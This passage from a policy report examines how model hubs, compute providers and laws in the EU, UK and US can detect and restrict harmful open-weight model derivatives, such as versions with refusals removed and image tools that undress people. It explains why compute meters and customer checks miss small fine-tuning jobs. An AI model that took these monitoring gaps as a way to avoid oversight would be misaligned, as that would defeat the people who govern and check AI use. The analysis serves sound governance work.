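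A more accurate classifier might not have helped, because an attacker could submit the same text. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider had no way to verify who was asking and where the logs came from. If it could have verified both, it could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined develops technology for this kind of verification, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But a simpler arrangement, such as approving security teams in advance, would address the same gap.

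This is a single incident, and nobody has published how many legitimate security requests such filters block or how many attacks they prevent. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready.

### What a file can show and what depends on use

The ESGI brief for the Bristol project, like Gorwa and Veale, distinguishes what a model can do from what its maker intended. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that what an adapter can do depends partly on which other adapters users combine it with. They therefore test only whether someone trained the adapter directly on forbidden material.

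| Rule | What a provider has to examine |
|---|---|
| No copies of a banned file | The file's hash |
| No malicious code | The file and its accompanying code, though scanners miss some |
| Derivatives must carry the original's licence | The weights, if the models have the same architecture, and the model card |
| No adapters trained on abuse images | The weights or the model's inner activity, though the tests are still experimental |
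| No models of certain celebrities | The model's inner activity, with example pictures of each person |
| No apps that undress people | The app's response to a test picture |
| No sexual images without consent | The image and whether the person agreed |
| No harassment, fraud or unauthorised hacking | What the user does, from logs, complaints or a police investigation |

A provider can make a rule easier to check by removing the part that depends on how a model is used, as Civitai did when it banned all models of real people. A hub could ban every model whose refusals have been removed. It could then test for refusals directly, without guessing what Night Heron's maker intended, but the crime writer would also lose access to the model.

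## What compute providers can see and stop

A model hub can test a derivative because the uploader has given it the file. A compute provider may store the same file, but it has usually promised customers not to inspect their data. It does know who is paying and how long the processors run, and it can switch them off. Several researchers want to use this knowledge and control to enforce AI rules, though they had the largest AI developers in mind, not hobbyists who retrain a published model.

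### Four roles and a customer check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they record who their customers are and how much computation each one uses. As verifiers, they check that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they claim. As enforcers, they limit or withdraw service. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

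If a law required developers to notify the government before training a very large model, a compute provider could withhold processors until the customer proved it had done so. The provider could then compare actual use with what the customer declared. If the two didn't match, it could slow or stop the job, report the customer or close the account. Providers could also enforce safety rules through their own terms of service.

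*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud providers run know-your-customer checks, as banks do, on any customer whose total computing operations exceed a threshold set by the US government. Providers can calculate that total from the chip-hours they already bill. For customers above the threshold, they would verify identities, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matches a high-risk profile, and the government could tell them to refuse service. When the paper was written, US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI processors.

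One argument for overseeing access to rented compute, rather than relying only on export controls for chips, is that a provider can end rented access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. Similarly, nobody can recall published weights, but a provider can cut off access to hosted inference.

Both papers limit their proposals to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Heim and colleagues want to cover customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and to exempt individuals and small firms. Egan and Heim do not cover the computation used to run models after training. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider also excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model, although they add that the same roles could help there. The companion app built on the fictional Night Heron would probably get its answers through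 such a service.

The securer role does little for an open-weight model because anyone can download the weights without stealing them. The other three roles depend on whether a provider can notice the derivative.

### Fine-tuning takes about three hours

A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing each token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, which gives the 6.

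Suppose Heron has 70 billion parameters and the crime writer trains it on 10 million tokens, or about 75 long novels. Fine-tuning takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A data-centre GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computation, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The job would take 10,500 GPU-seconds, or just under three GPU-hours, and cost perhaps $10.

US rules have used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a very large model. The crime writer's job is about 24 million times smaller. If each of the 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's count of models with refusals removed had taken as much computation as that job, the total would still be about 2,800 times below the threshold. The actual total is lower, because many of the repositories hold repackaged copies that needed no training.

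The real figure could be several times higher or lower. Training only an adapter saves roughly a third of the operations, and some people edit the weights without training. Failed attempts and idle processors increase the total. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the job would have to be 240,000 times larger to trigger a check.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold low enough to catch this job would also cover anyone who rents one GPU for an afternoon, including students and small companies. Providers could check all those customers' identities, as some already check payment details, but they could no longer use the amount of computation to tell which customers deserved attention.

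A regulator could instead count the computation that went into the original model. The US export rule of January 2025 did this, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). It controlled the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations and included later fine-tuning in the total. Under that method, a slightly modified version of a very large model still counts as very large. But the provider's meter would still show three GPU-hours, so the provider would have to know which model the customer had loaded to apply the rule. The 2025 rule also exempted published weights, so it would not have covered Night Heron.

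### Large models need more memory than most people have

Training is a single job, but a model needs memory whenever someone runs it. The weights alone take up:

**memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8**

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, and users can compress them to about 4 bits with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 750 billion parameters needs 750 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 375 GB, for its weights. A running model also needs some working memory. The table compares this model with smaller ones, and all the sizes are examples.

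| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | What can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, 3.5 billion parameters | 16 | 7 GB | A gaming card |
| Text model, 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | A gaming card or a good laptop |
| Text model, 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | An expensive desktop computer |
| Text model, 750 billion | 4 | 375 GB | At least five data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each |
| Text model, 750 billion | 16 | 1,500 GB | At least 19 such GPUs |

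Many of the largest open-weight models use only some of their weights for each token. This makes them faster but hardly reduces the memory they need, because any of the weights may be used next. Some workstations have 512 GB of ordinary memory and can run such a model slowly. Organisations can also buy their own servers; Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines after the July 2026 attack. Most individuals who want to use a model this large still have to rent processors or pay a host.

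A compute provider has no power over somebody who makes fake nudes at home with an image model on a gaming graphics card. It has much more power over the use of a very large text model whose refusals have been removed, the type that matters most for serious cyberattacks, because most users cannot run one at home. This power could shrink as smaller models improve and personal computers gain memory.

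A provider also has power over businesses, even those that use modest models. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from Night Heron takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a third of a second on the same GPU. After 30,000 answers, the companion app has used as much computation as the fine-tuning did. If it gives a million answers a day, it needs at least four GPUs running around the clock, and more in practice because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does. Four GPUs are still too few to stand out in a large data centre, but the app needs them every day. The provider can therefore act whenever it learns of a problem, even months after launch, whereas it has only three hours to stop the fine-tuning job.

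### What accounts, meters and files reveal

A provider's account records contain the customer's name, contact details, payment method and IP addresses, but nothing about the model the customer uses. These records can link an account to a person after a crime, or show that a new customer is someone the provider has already banned.

Usage data shows how many processors a customer rents, for how long and how heavily the customer uses them. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use this data to recognise when a customer is training a very large model or running one at scale, and to estimate how much computation the job took. The data reveals less about small jobs. If a hospital adapted Heron to medical notes using as much text as the crime writer did, its usage data would show the same three GPU-hours.

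To tell these customers apart, a provider has to inspect the training data, the weights or the model's answers. Heim and colleagues therefore consider it currently impossible to act against a particular model unless the provider can observe the customer's code or data. But they call cutting off an account "highly feasible", since providers do it routinely.

Customers can use encryption to keep a cloud provider from reading their data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all encrypt stored data and let customers keep the keys. The data still has to be readable while a processor works on it, so the three companies also offer confidential computing, which does the work in a sealed-off part of the hardware that the provider's own staff cannot read. If a customer uses both, the provider can only see account information, measure usage and shut off service. A company that runs a model for its customers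 is better placed to see and stop misuse than one that rents out bare processors, because prompts and answers ordinarily pass through its own software.

Confidential computing might also help with enforcement. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the underlying data. For example, a customer might prove that it had loaded a model from an approved list. But the list would have to include every harmless derivative, and somebody would have to examine each new one before its maker could run it.

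### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft cut off the unit in September and said it had not read the unit's files.

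Microsoft opened a review. Brad Smith, its president, said the reviewers had relied on the company's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and had not accessed the customer's content. They found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

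Microsoft could therefore enforce a rule about use without decrypting anything. It withdrew particular services instead of ending the whole relationship, a more precise response than Amazon's suspension of Parler. But it needed outsiders to know where to look. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had reported no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and had said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

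According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August report, so the withdrawal probably made its work harder without destroying the archive. Someone who makes a derivative model could move it much more easily, since even the 750-billion-parameter model in the table fits on one disk.

The case is a poor guide to how a provider would treat smaller customers. Unit 8200 was a large government client with dedicated staff at Microsoft, and journalists, employees and campaigners were pressing the company to act. A customer with four GPUs leaves fewer emails to review and gets no press attention. An investigation of such a customer would be prompted by a complaint from a victim, a hub or the police, rather than by a report like the Guardian's.

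### Constitutional limits on compelled monitoring

If providers rarely learn about harmful models on their own, a government might order them to look. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that such an order could violate the US Constitution in two ways.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not ordinarily restrict private companies, but Lu argues that a provider may become the government's agent if it has no purpose of its own for examining customers' data. Lu also argues that customers who encrypt files stored on somebody else's computers can reasonably expect privacy, because they have taken active steps to keep those files private.

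The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu treats code as expression, so an order to write a decryption tool would force a provider to express something that conflicts with its values and its promises to customers. Asking providers for subjective judgements, such as whether a model might be dangerous, is also legally more doubtful than asking them for facts.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that they do not need to see the contents of customers' workloads. Heim and colleagues rely mainly on billing and usage data that providers already hold. They add that the customers concerned are a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR protect data about companies less strictly than data about people. Lu accepts much of this. The Fourth Amendment generally gives people weaker protection for information they have given a business, and Lu concludes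 that this weaker protection may well apply to usage figures. Requiring providers to report processing power or the length of a training run is probably constitutional too.

That reply works for frontier training but not for derivatives. Providers cannot tell Night Heron from a medical model by usage figures, so to find harmful models among small jobs they would have to inspect the jobs' contents, which is what Lu objects to. Many of the customers would also be individuals, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to leave alone.

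A second reply is that customers can consent to having their files scanned. A scan looks less like a government search if the provider's terms clearly allow it and the provider does it to protect its own business. Lu agrees but thinks consent depends on how specific and clear the terms are. A court might also reject the First Amendment argument by treating a decryption tool as a working part of a product rather than a statement. Both objections concern what the government compels, so neither would have prevented Microsoft from enforcing its own terms.

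### US rules, from customer reports to rented chips

US rules on cloud computing have focused on foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries.

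In October 2023, President Biden ordered measures to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. BIS proposed a rule on 29 January 2024. According to Lu, it would have required US providers to report foreigners' training runs if the model could help with malicious cyber activity, along with the customer's name, address, means of payment, email and internet addresses. The proposed rule did not explain how to determine what a model could do, and left that to the Secretary of Commerce. It applied to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so it might have covered a foreign customer's version of the 70-billion-parameter Heron, if the provider had been able to recognise it.

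President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The draft rule also implemented an earlier order from Trump's first term, so the revocation removed only part of the rule's legal basis.

In Biden's last days in office, BIS had issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created the export category for closed model weights with the 10²⁶ threshold. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. An older restriction, in effect since November 2023, still applied, as a legal article on Mondaq explains. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country.

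In January 2026 BIS returned to customer checks, this time in its terms for licences to export certain chips to China. Among other conditions, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains how it works. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered,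 or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work together. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to about 750 such chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier calculation, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit is strict for a company that wants to train a frontier model,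 but the same 750 chips could repeat the crime writer's fine-tuning job about 6,000 times a day.

Overseas data centres serving companies from the listed countries will have to identify their end users to comply with the rule, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. These checks cover who owns the customer and how much computing power it gets, but not which model it runs or whether that model refuses harmful requests. The rule also doesn't apply to an American who rents one GPU in Virginia.

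The November rule also deleted the export category for model weights. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may still change.

### Export controls and published weights

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". By the calculations above, rented processors are a good chokepoint for training frontier models or running very large ones, but a poor chokepoint for fine-tuning.

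Khawam begins with a closed-model case. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Corgea, a software security company, wrote that the government lifted the controls three weeks later.

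In this episode, the enforcer could shut off access but did not have the customer data, so Americans lost access along with everybody else. A similar order about an open-weight model would affect only the hosts that run it.

In 2026, news that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models drew public attention to the role of hosts. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), one industry response asked for continued access to these models, with "proportionate safeguards for hosting" and for checking where models come from. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Several signatories earn money from hosting open-weight models or selling the chips that run them. Even so, a duty on hosts would be narrower than a ban on the weights. Truth on the Market's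 *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes ineffective export controls and also says companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access to open weights without other measures moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Export controls have worked reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace, so the paper proposes building checks into the hardware, starting with voluntary trials on the next generation of chips. Such checks could let data centres verify a workload without reading it, but they would not affect the gaming cards people already own.

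## What the law requires, permits and protects

Amazon dropped Parler under its own terms of service, and Civitai banned models of real people mainly to keep its payment partners; no court had ordered either removal. Lawmakers have since created some duties concerning AI-made sexual images, but the laws differ in what they target. The European Union bans certain running systems, Britain bans tools in any form, including files, and the United States requires platforms to take down the images. These differences determine which company has to act and whether the law covers someone who runs a model at home.

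### The EU bans systems that undress people

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The rule on intimate imagery covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons or pictures of invented adults.

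A provider, roughly whoever first offers a system in the EU under their own name, breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material. A provider whose system has another purpose also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification. As safeguards, the regulation suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Anyone who offers an unfiltered Space in the EU with one of the models that undressed people in AI Forensics' audit now probably breaks the law.

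The ban applies to AI systems, and *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model becomes a system only when somebody combines it with other components, such as a user interface. An undressing adapter hosted on a hub as a bare file therefore probably falls outside the ban, but a Space that loads the adapter and lets visitors upload a photograph falls within it. An open-source licence does not exempt the Space, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices. Authorities may consider the open release only when deciding what a provider can reasonably do after people get around its safeguards.

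It is also unclear how much work counts as a "significant technical modification". Some image programs let users add an adapter in a few clicks. If adding one is a significant modification, the program's maker answers only for what the program does as supplied, but if it isn't, the maker may have to anticipate adapters that undress people in images. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

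The ban also covers use, but only by a "deployer" who intends to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. So a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home probably doesn't violate this ban, though they may break national criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act also applies to providers abroad if people use the system's output in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An anonymous uploader faces little risk from either rule, so regulators have an incentive to approach the companies that distribute the tools. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. It did so under a different law, the Digital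 Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, and did not name Hugging Face.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, think the EU's rules still miss most of the harm from deepfake pornography, because the strongest duties fall on the largest platforms while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often abroad. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked about one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. That figure includes search results for pages that may never have held such an image, but eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models, and they want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve.

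### British offences cover the file itself

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so the offence covers an adapter even if nobody has run it. Unlike the EU and US rules described here, the offence can also apply to someone who keeps a copy at home after a hub has deleted the original, because it covers possession.

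The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) gave 29 June as its starting date. But the Act's provisions generally start on a day that a minister chooses, and the official text still showed no date set for this offence.

A second offence, in force in England and Wales since 29 June, is making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets a maximum sentence of three years in prison, but does not make possessing such a tool a crime. The court must decide whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied the thing to create such images. It is a defence to have taken all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without consent. The Home Office's *Making or supplying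 purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

An adapter that its uploader advertises for undressing women clearly meets the reasonable-person test. A general image model probably doesn't, even if it can make the same pictures. A blandly named model of an actress's face is harder to judge, because it can also make innocent portraits. A court might look at the sample pictures and what else the uploader has published.

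Under both offences, a host commits no crime by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and if it promptly removes the file or blocks access on finding out. A hub subject to British law would now take a serious risk if it left reported deepfake models online, as Hugging Face did in 2025. However, the exemption gives hubs no reason to search for such models, because a hub that tests its own catalogue must then act on what it finds.

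People who run sites may also face charges personally. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Act targets those who provide, maintain or moderate websites that others use to share abuse imagery.

The EU may follow Britain's approach to child abuse tools. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting abuse material, describes a provisional agreement on a new criminal law directive. The directive addresses AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce such material. In early December it still needed formal adoption, after which each member state would have to write it into national law.

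### The US removal duty covers only pictures

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required sites and apps that mainly carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these removal rules.

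The duty does not cover an adapter, even one that only makes fake nudes of real people, because a file of weights is not an image of a person. If the adapter's page showed a fake nude of a real woman, she could make the hub remove the picture, but the hub could leave the adapter online. She would also have to find each picture herself. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and does not require them to give the person who posted it a chance to respond.

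Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* introduces a similar 48-hour duty for intimate images. The EU sets no fixed deadline.

Federal policy otherwise places few restrictions on published weights. A framework the US government issued in August 2026 states that it does not restrict open models after release. The framework cannot repeal the Take It Down Act or the laws against fraud, hacking and threats, but those laws apply to what people do with a model and do not require a hub to delete Night Heron, the fictional crime writer's model.

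| Law | Status | Weights | Running service | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Probably not on their own | Yes | Covers professional users who intend to make the material |
| UK offence, child abuse image tools | Enacted; not in force in late August 2026 | Yes, including possession | Yes | Other laws apply |
| UK offence, intimate image tools | In force since 29 June 2026 | Yes, if someone makes or supplies them for that use | Yes | Other laws apply |
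| US Take It Down Act | Removal duty since 19 May 2026 | No | No | Yes, at the victim's request |

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

Apart from its bans, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report incidents.

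Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original:

**C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3**

If Heron's developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate used for the crime writer's job (6 × parameters × tokens). The threshold for counting as a provider is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The crime writer's job used 4.2 × 10¹⁸, about 500,000 times fewer. At the same prices, reaching the threshold would cost around $5 million instead of $10.

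If the modifier cannot find out how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is 10²³ operations, so the crime writer's modification would still be below that one-third limit by a factor of about 8,000.

Almost nobody who fine-tunes a model at home will therefore have a provider's duties. The guidelines use computation as an indicator of how much a modification changes a model. It is a poor indicator here because removing a model's refusals takes very little computation and greatly changes what the model will do. Teaching it a new language could take far more computation and add no danger. Even someone whose modification exceeds the computation threshold has a provider's duties only for that modification.

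The company that builds the companion app on Night Heron, by contrast, offers a complete AI system, so it must tell users they are talking to a machine. It would also be subject to the undressing ban if the app made images.

### What US law lets companies host or remove

In the United States, a hub can usually keep or delete a model without much fear of a civil lawsuit, mainly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. One clause stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Another protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. Neither clause blocks federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

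Section 230 protects storing model files more clearly than running models. The hobbyist provided Night Heron's weights, but a host's machines generate the companion app's answers, and Section 230 does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the information. A host could argue that it supplied only electricity and hardware, because the hobbyist made the model and the user wrote the prompt. Courts have not settled this, so running a derivative model carries more legal risk than storing it.

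The First Amendment gives companies a second form of protection. Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social networks could remove or demote posts. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expression, and that the government may not change it to achieve a better balance of views.

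A hub that ranks, labels and delists models does something similar, but a company that rents out processors does not. The Court did not decide how its reasoning applies to services other than feeds. A state law requiring cloud companies to serve every lawful customer might be more likely to survive a court challenge than one specifying which models a hub must feature.

A company that describes its moderation as its own expression can also weaken its defence under Section 230. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that a platform's recommendations are its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect TikTok from a claim about them. By that reasoning, a hub would be more exposed to liability if it promoted a dangerous model on its front page than if it only stored the file. Other courts have read Section 230's protection more broadly.

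### Cox v. Sony and customers who break the law

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so hosts and internet providers used to have a strong reason to drop customers accused of infringement. Record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who shared music illegally. Cox cut off very few of those subscribers, and in 2019 a jury awarded Sony and other companies $1 billion. An appeals court later threw out the award but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

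In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. A provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A provider is not liable merely because it continues to serve a customer it knows is infringing.

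A compute provider that ignores complaints about one customer among thousands now looks much like Cox. A site that offered only models for copying particular artists' protected work would look more like a service tailored to infringement. The decision concerns copyright, so it does not settle who is liable if a hosted derivative model produces malware or threats. But it gives providers one less reason to act against customers on a complaint alone.

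### When an official asks for a removal

A company that deletes a lawful model does not violate the First Amendment, but an official who forced it to do so might. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, told the insurer Lloyd's that the state would be less interested in the insurer's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but they may not coerce a company into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

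Courts ask whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably convey a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's wording and tone, any power the official has over the company, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Congressional staff asked Amazon about WikiLeaks shortly before Amazon removed it in 2010. Those questions alone would probably not meet this test, since congressional staff cannot fine a company. The same questions from an agency deciding on one of Amazon's licences would look more like a threat.

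In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and several social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the officials had gone too far, because none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek an order against future pressure. They had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their speech because of a particular official's actions, and that the order would prevent this. This was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had removed some before the officials contacted them.

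An uploader who doesn't know who contacted the hub would find both tests hard to meet. Hugging Face's published records, for example, do not show whether an official asked it to remove the models of Xi Jinping singing. Hubs also have their own policies against malware and sexual deepfakes, which they can often cite as the reason for a removal that an official wanted.

An uploader might also have to prove that a model is speech. In Junger v. Daley (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read weights for that purpose. A lawyer could argue that weights are like a book that only a machine can read, or that they are a device whose outputs are speech only when a person uses them to say something. The first argument would help Night Heron's maker more.

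### How a removed model goes through EU procedure

Suppose the crime writer lives in Lyon, and somebody reports Night Heron to a large hub as a tool for harassment. Under the DSA, the report has to explain why the model is illegal and give its exact web address, usually along with the sender's name and email. If the illegality is obvious without detailed legal analysis, the hub now knows of it and risks liability unless it acts quickly. The hub didn't have to look for the model before the report, because the DSA rules out any general duty to monitor what users store.

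Night Heron is probably legal, since a model is not illegal just because it could write a threat. The hub can still remove it for breaking the hub's terms, but the DSA requires companies to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. A clause that allows removal at a company's sole discretion therefore gives the company less freedom in the EU than in the United States.

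The hub does not have to warn the writer in advance, but it must send a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the law or term that the model broke, and the ways to appeal. The duty also applies when a hub makes a model less visible, so the hub cannot demote Night Heron without telling the writer.

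The writer then has at least six months to complain to the hub free of charge. The hub may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. If the writer shows that Night Heron broke neither the law nor the terms, the hub has to restore it. Anyone who reported the model, such as a blackmail victim, has the same right to complain if the hub leaves it up.

If the hub rejects the complaint, the writer can take it to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. The hub pays the fees if the writer wins, but it does not have to follow the decision.

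Users can go to court at any stage, and a court can issue a binding order. In 2021, before the DSA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to restore users' posts. The court accepted that Facebook could ban hate speech, but found its terms unfair because they did not guarantee that users would learn of a removal and have a chance to respond.

| DSA duty | Model hub | Cloud host | App store |
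|---|---|---|---|
| Handle reports of illegal content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a statement of reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run an internal complaint system | Yes, unless small | No | Yes, unless small |
| Take part in outside dispute procedures | Yes, unless small | No | Yes, unless small |
| Send its statements to a public EU database | Yes, unless small | No | Yes, unless small |
| Assess and reduce risks to society | Only if very large | No | Apple's and Google's stores: yes |

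The hub and the app store have more duties than a cloud host because they spread users' uploads to the public, while a cloud host mainly stores data for its customers. If a cloud host shuts down the companion app, it must give reasons but doesn't have to run an appeal system. A company counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Civitai had a tiny staff, so it may have been exempt as a small company from offering uploaders an appeal when its rules first changed in 2023.

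### What an American uploader has instead

If the crime writer lived in Ohio and used an American hub, no federal law would entitle the writer to reasons for a removal or to an appeal. The writer's rights would come mainly from the hub's terms, which usually let it remove almost anything. Section 230 blocks many lawsuits over removals, though some courts allow a claim that a company broke a specific promise. A hub may offer American users its European appeal system, since one system is simpler to run than two, but the DSA does not entitle them to it.

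American law gives someone accused of copying a model a clearer way to get it restored than someone accused of making a harassment tool. If a hub removed Night Heron because Heron's developer complained of infringement, the writer could send a counter-notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Unless the developer sued, the hub would then have to restore the model within 10 to 14 business days to keep its legal protection against a claim by the writer.

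### Public data on removed models is scarce

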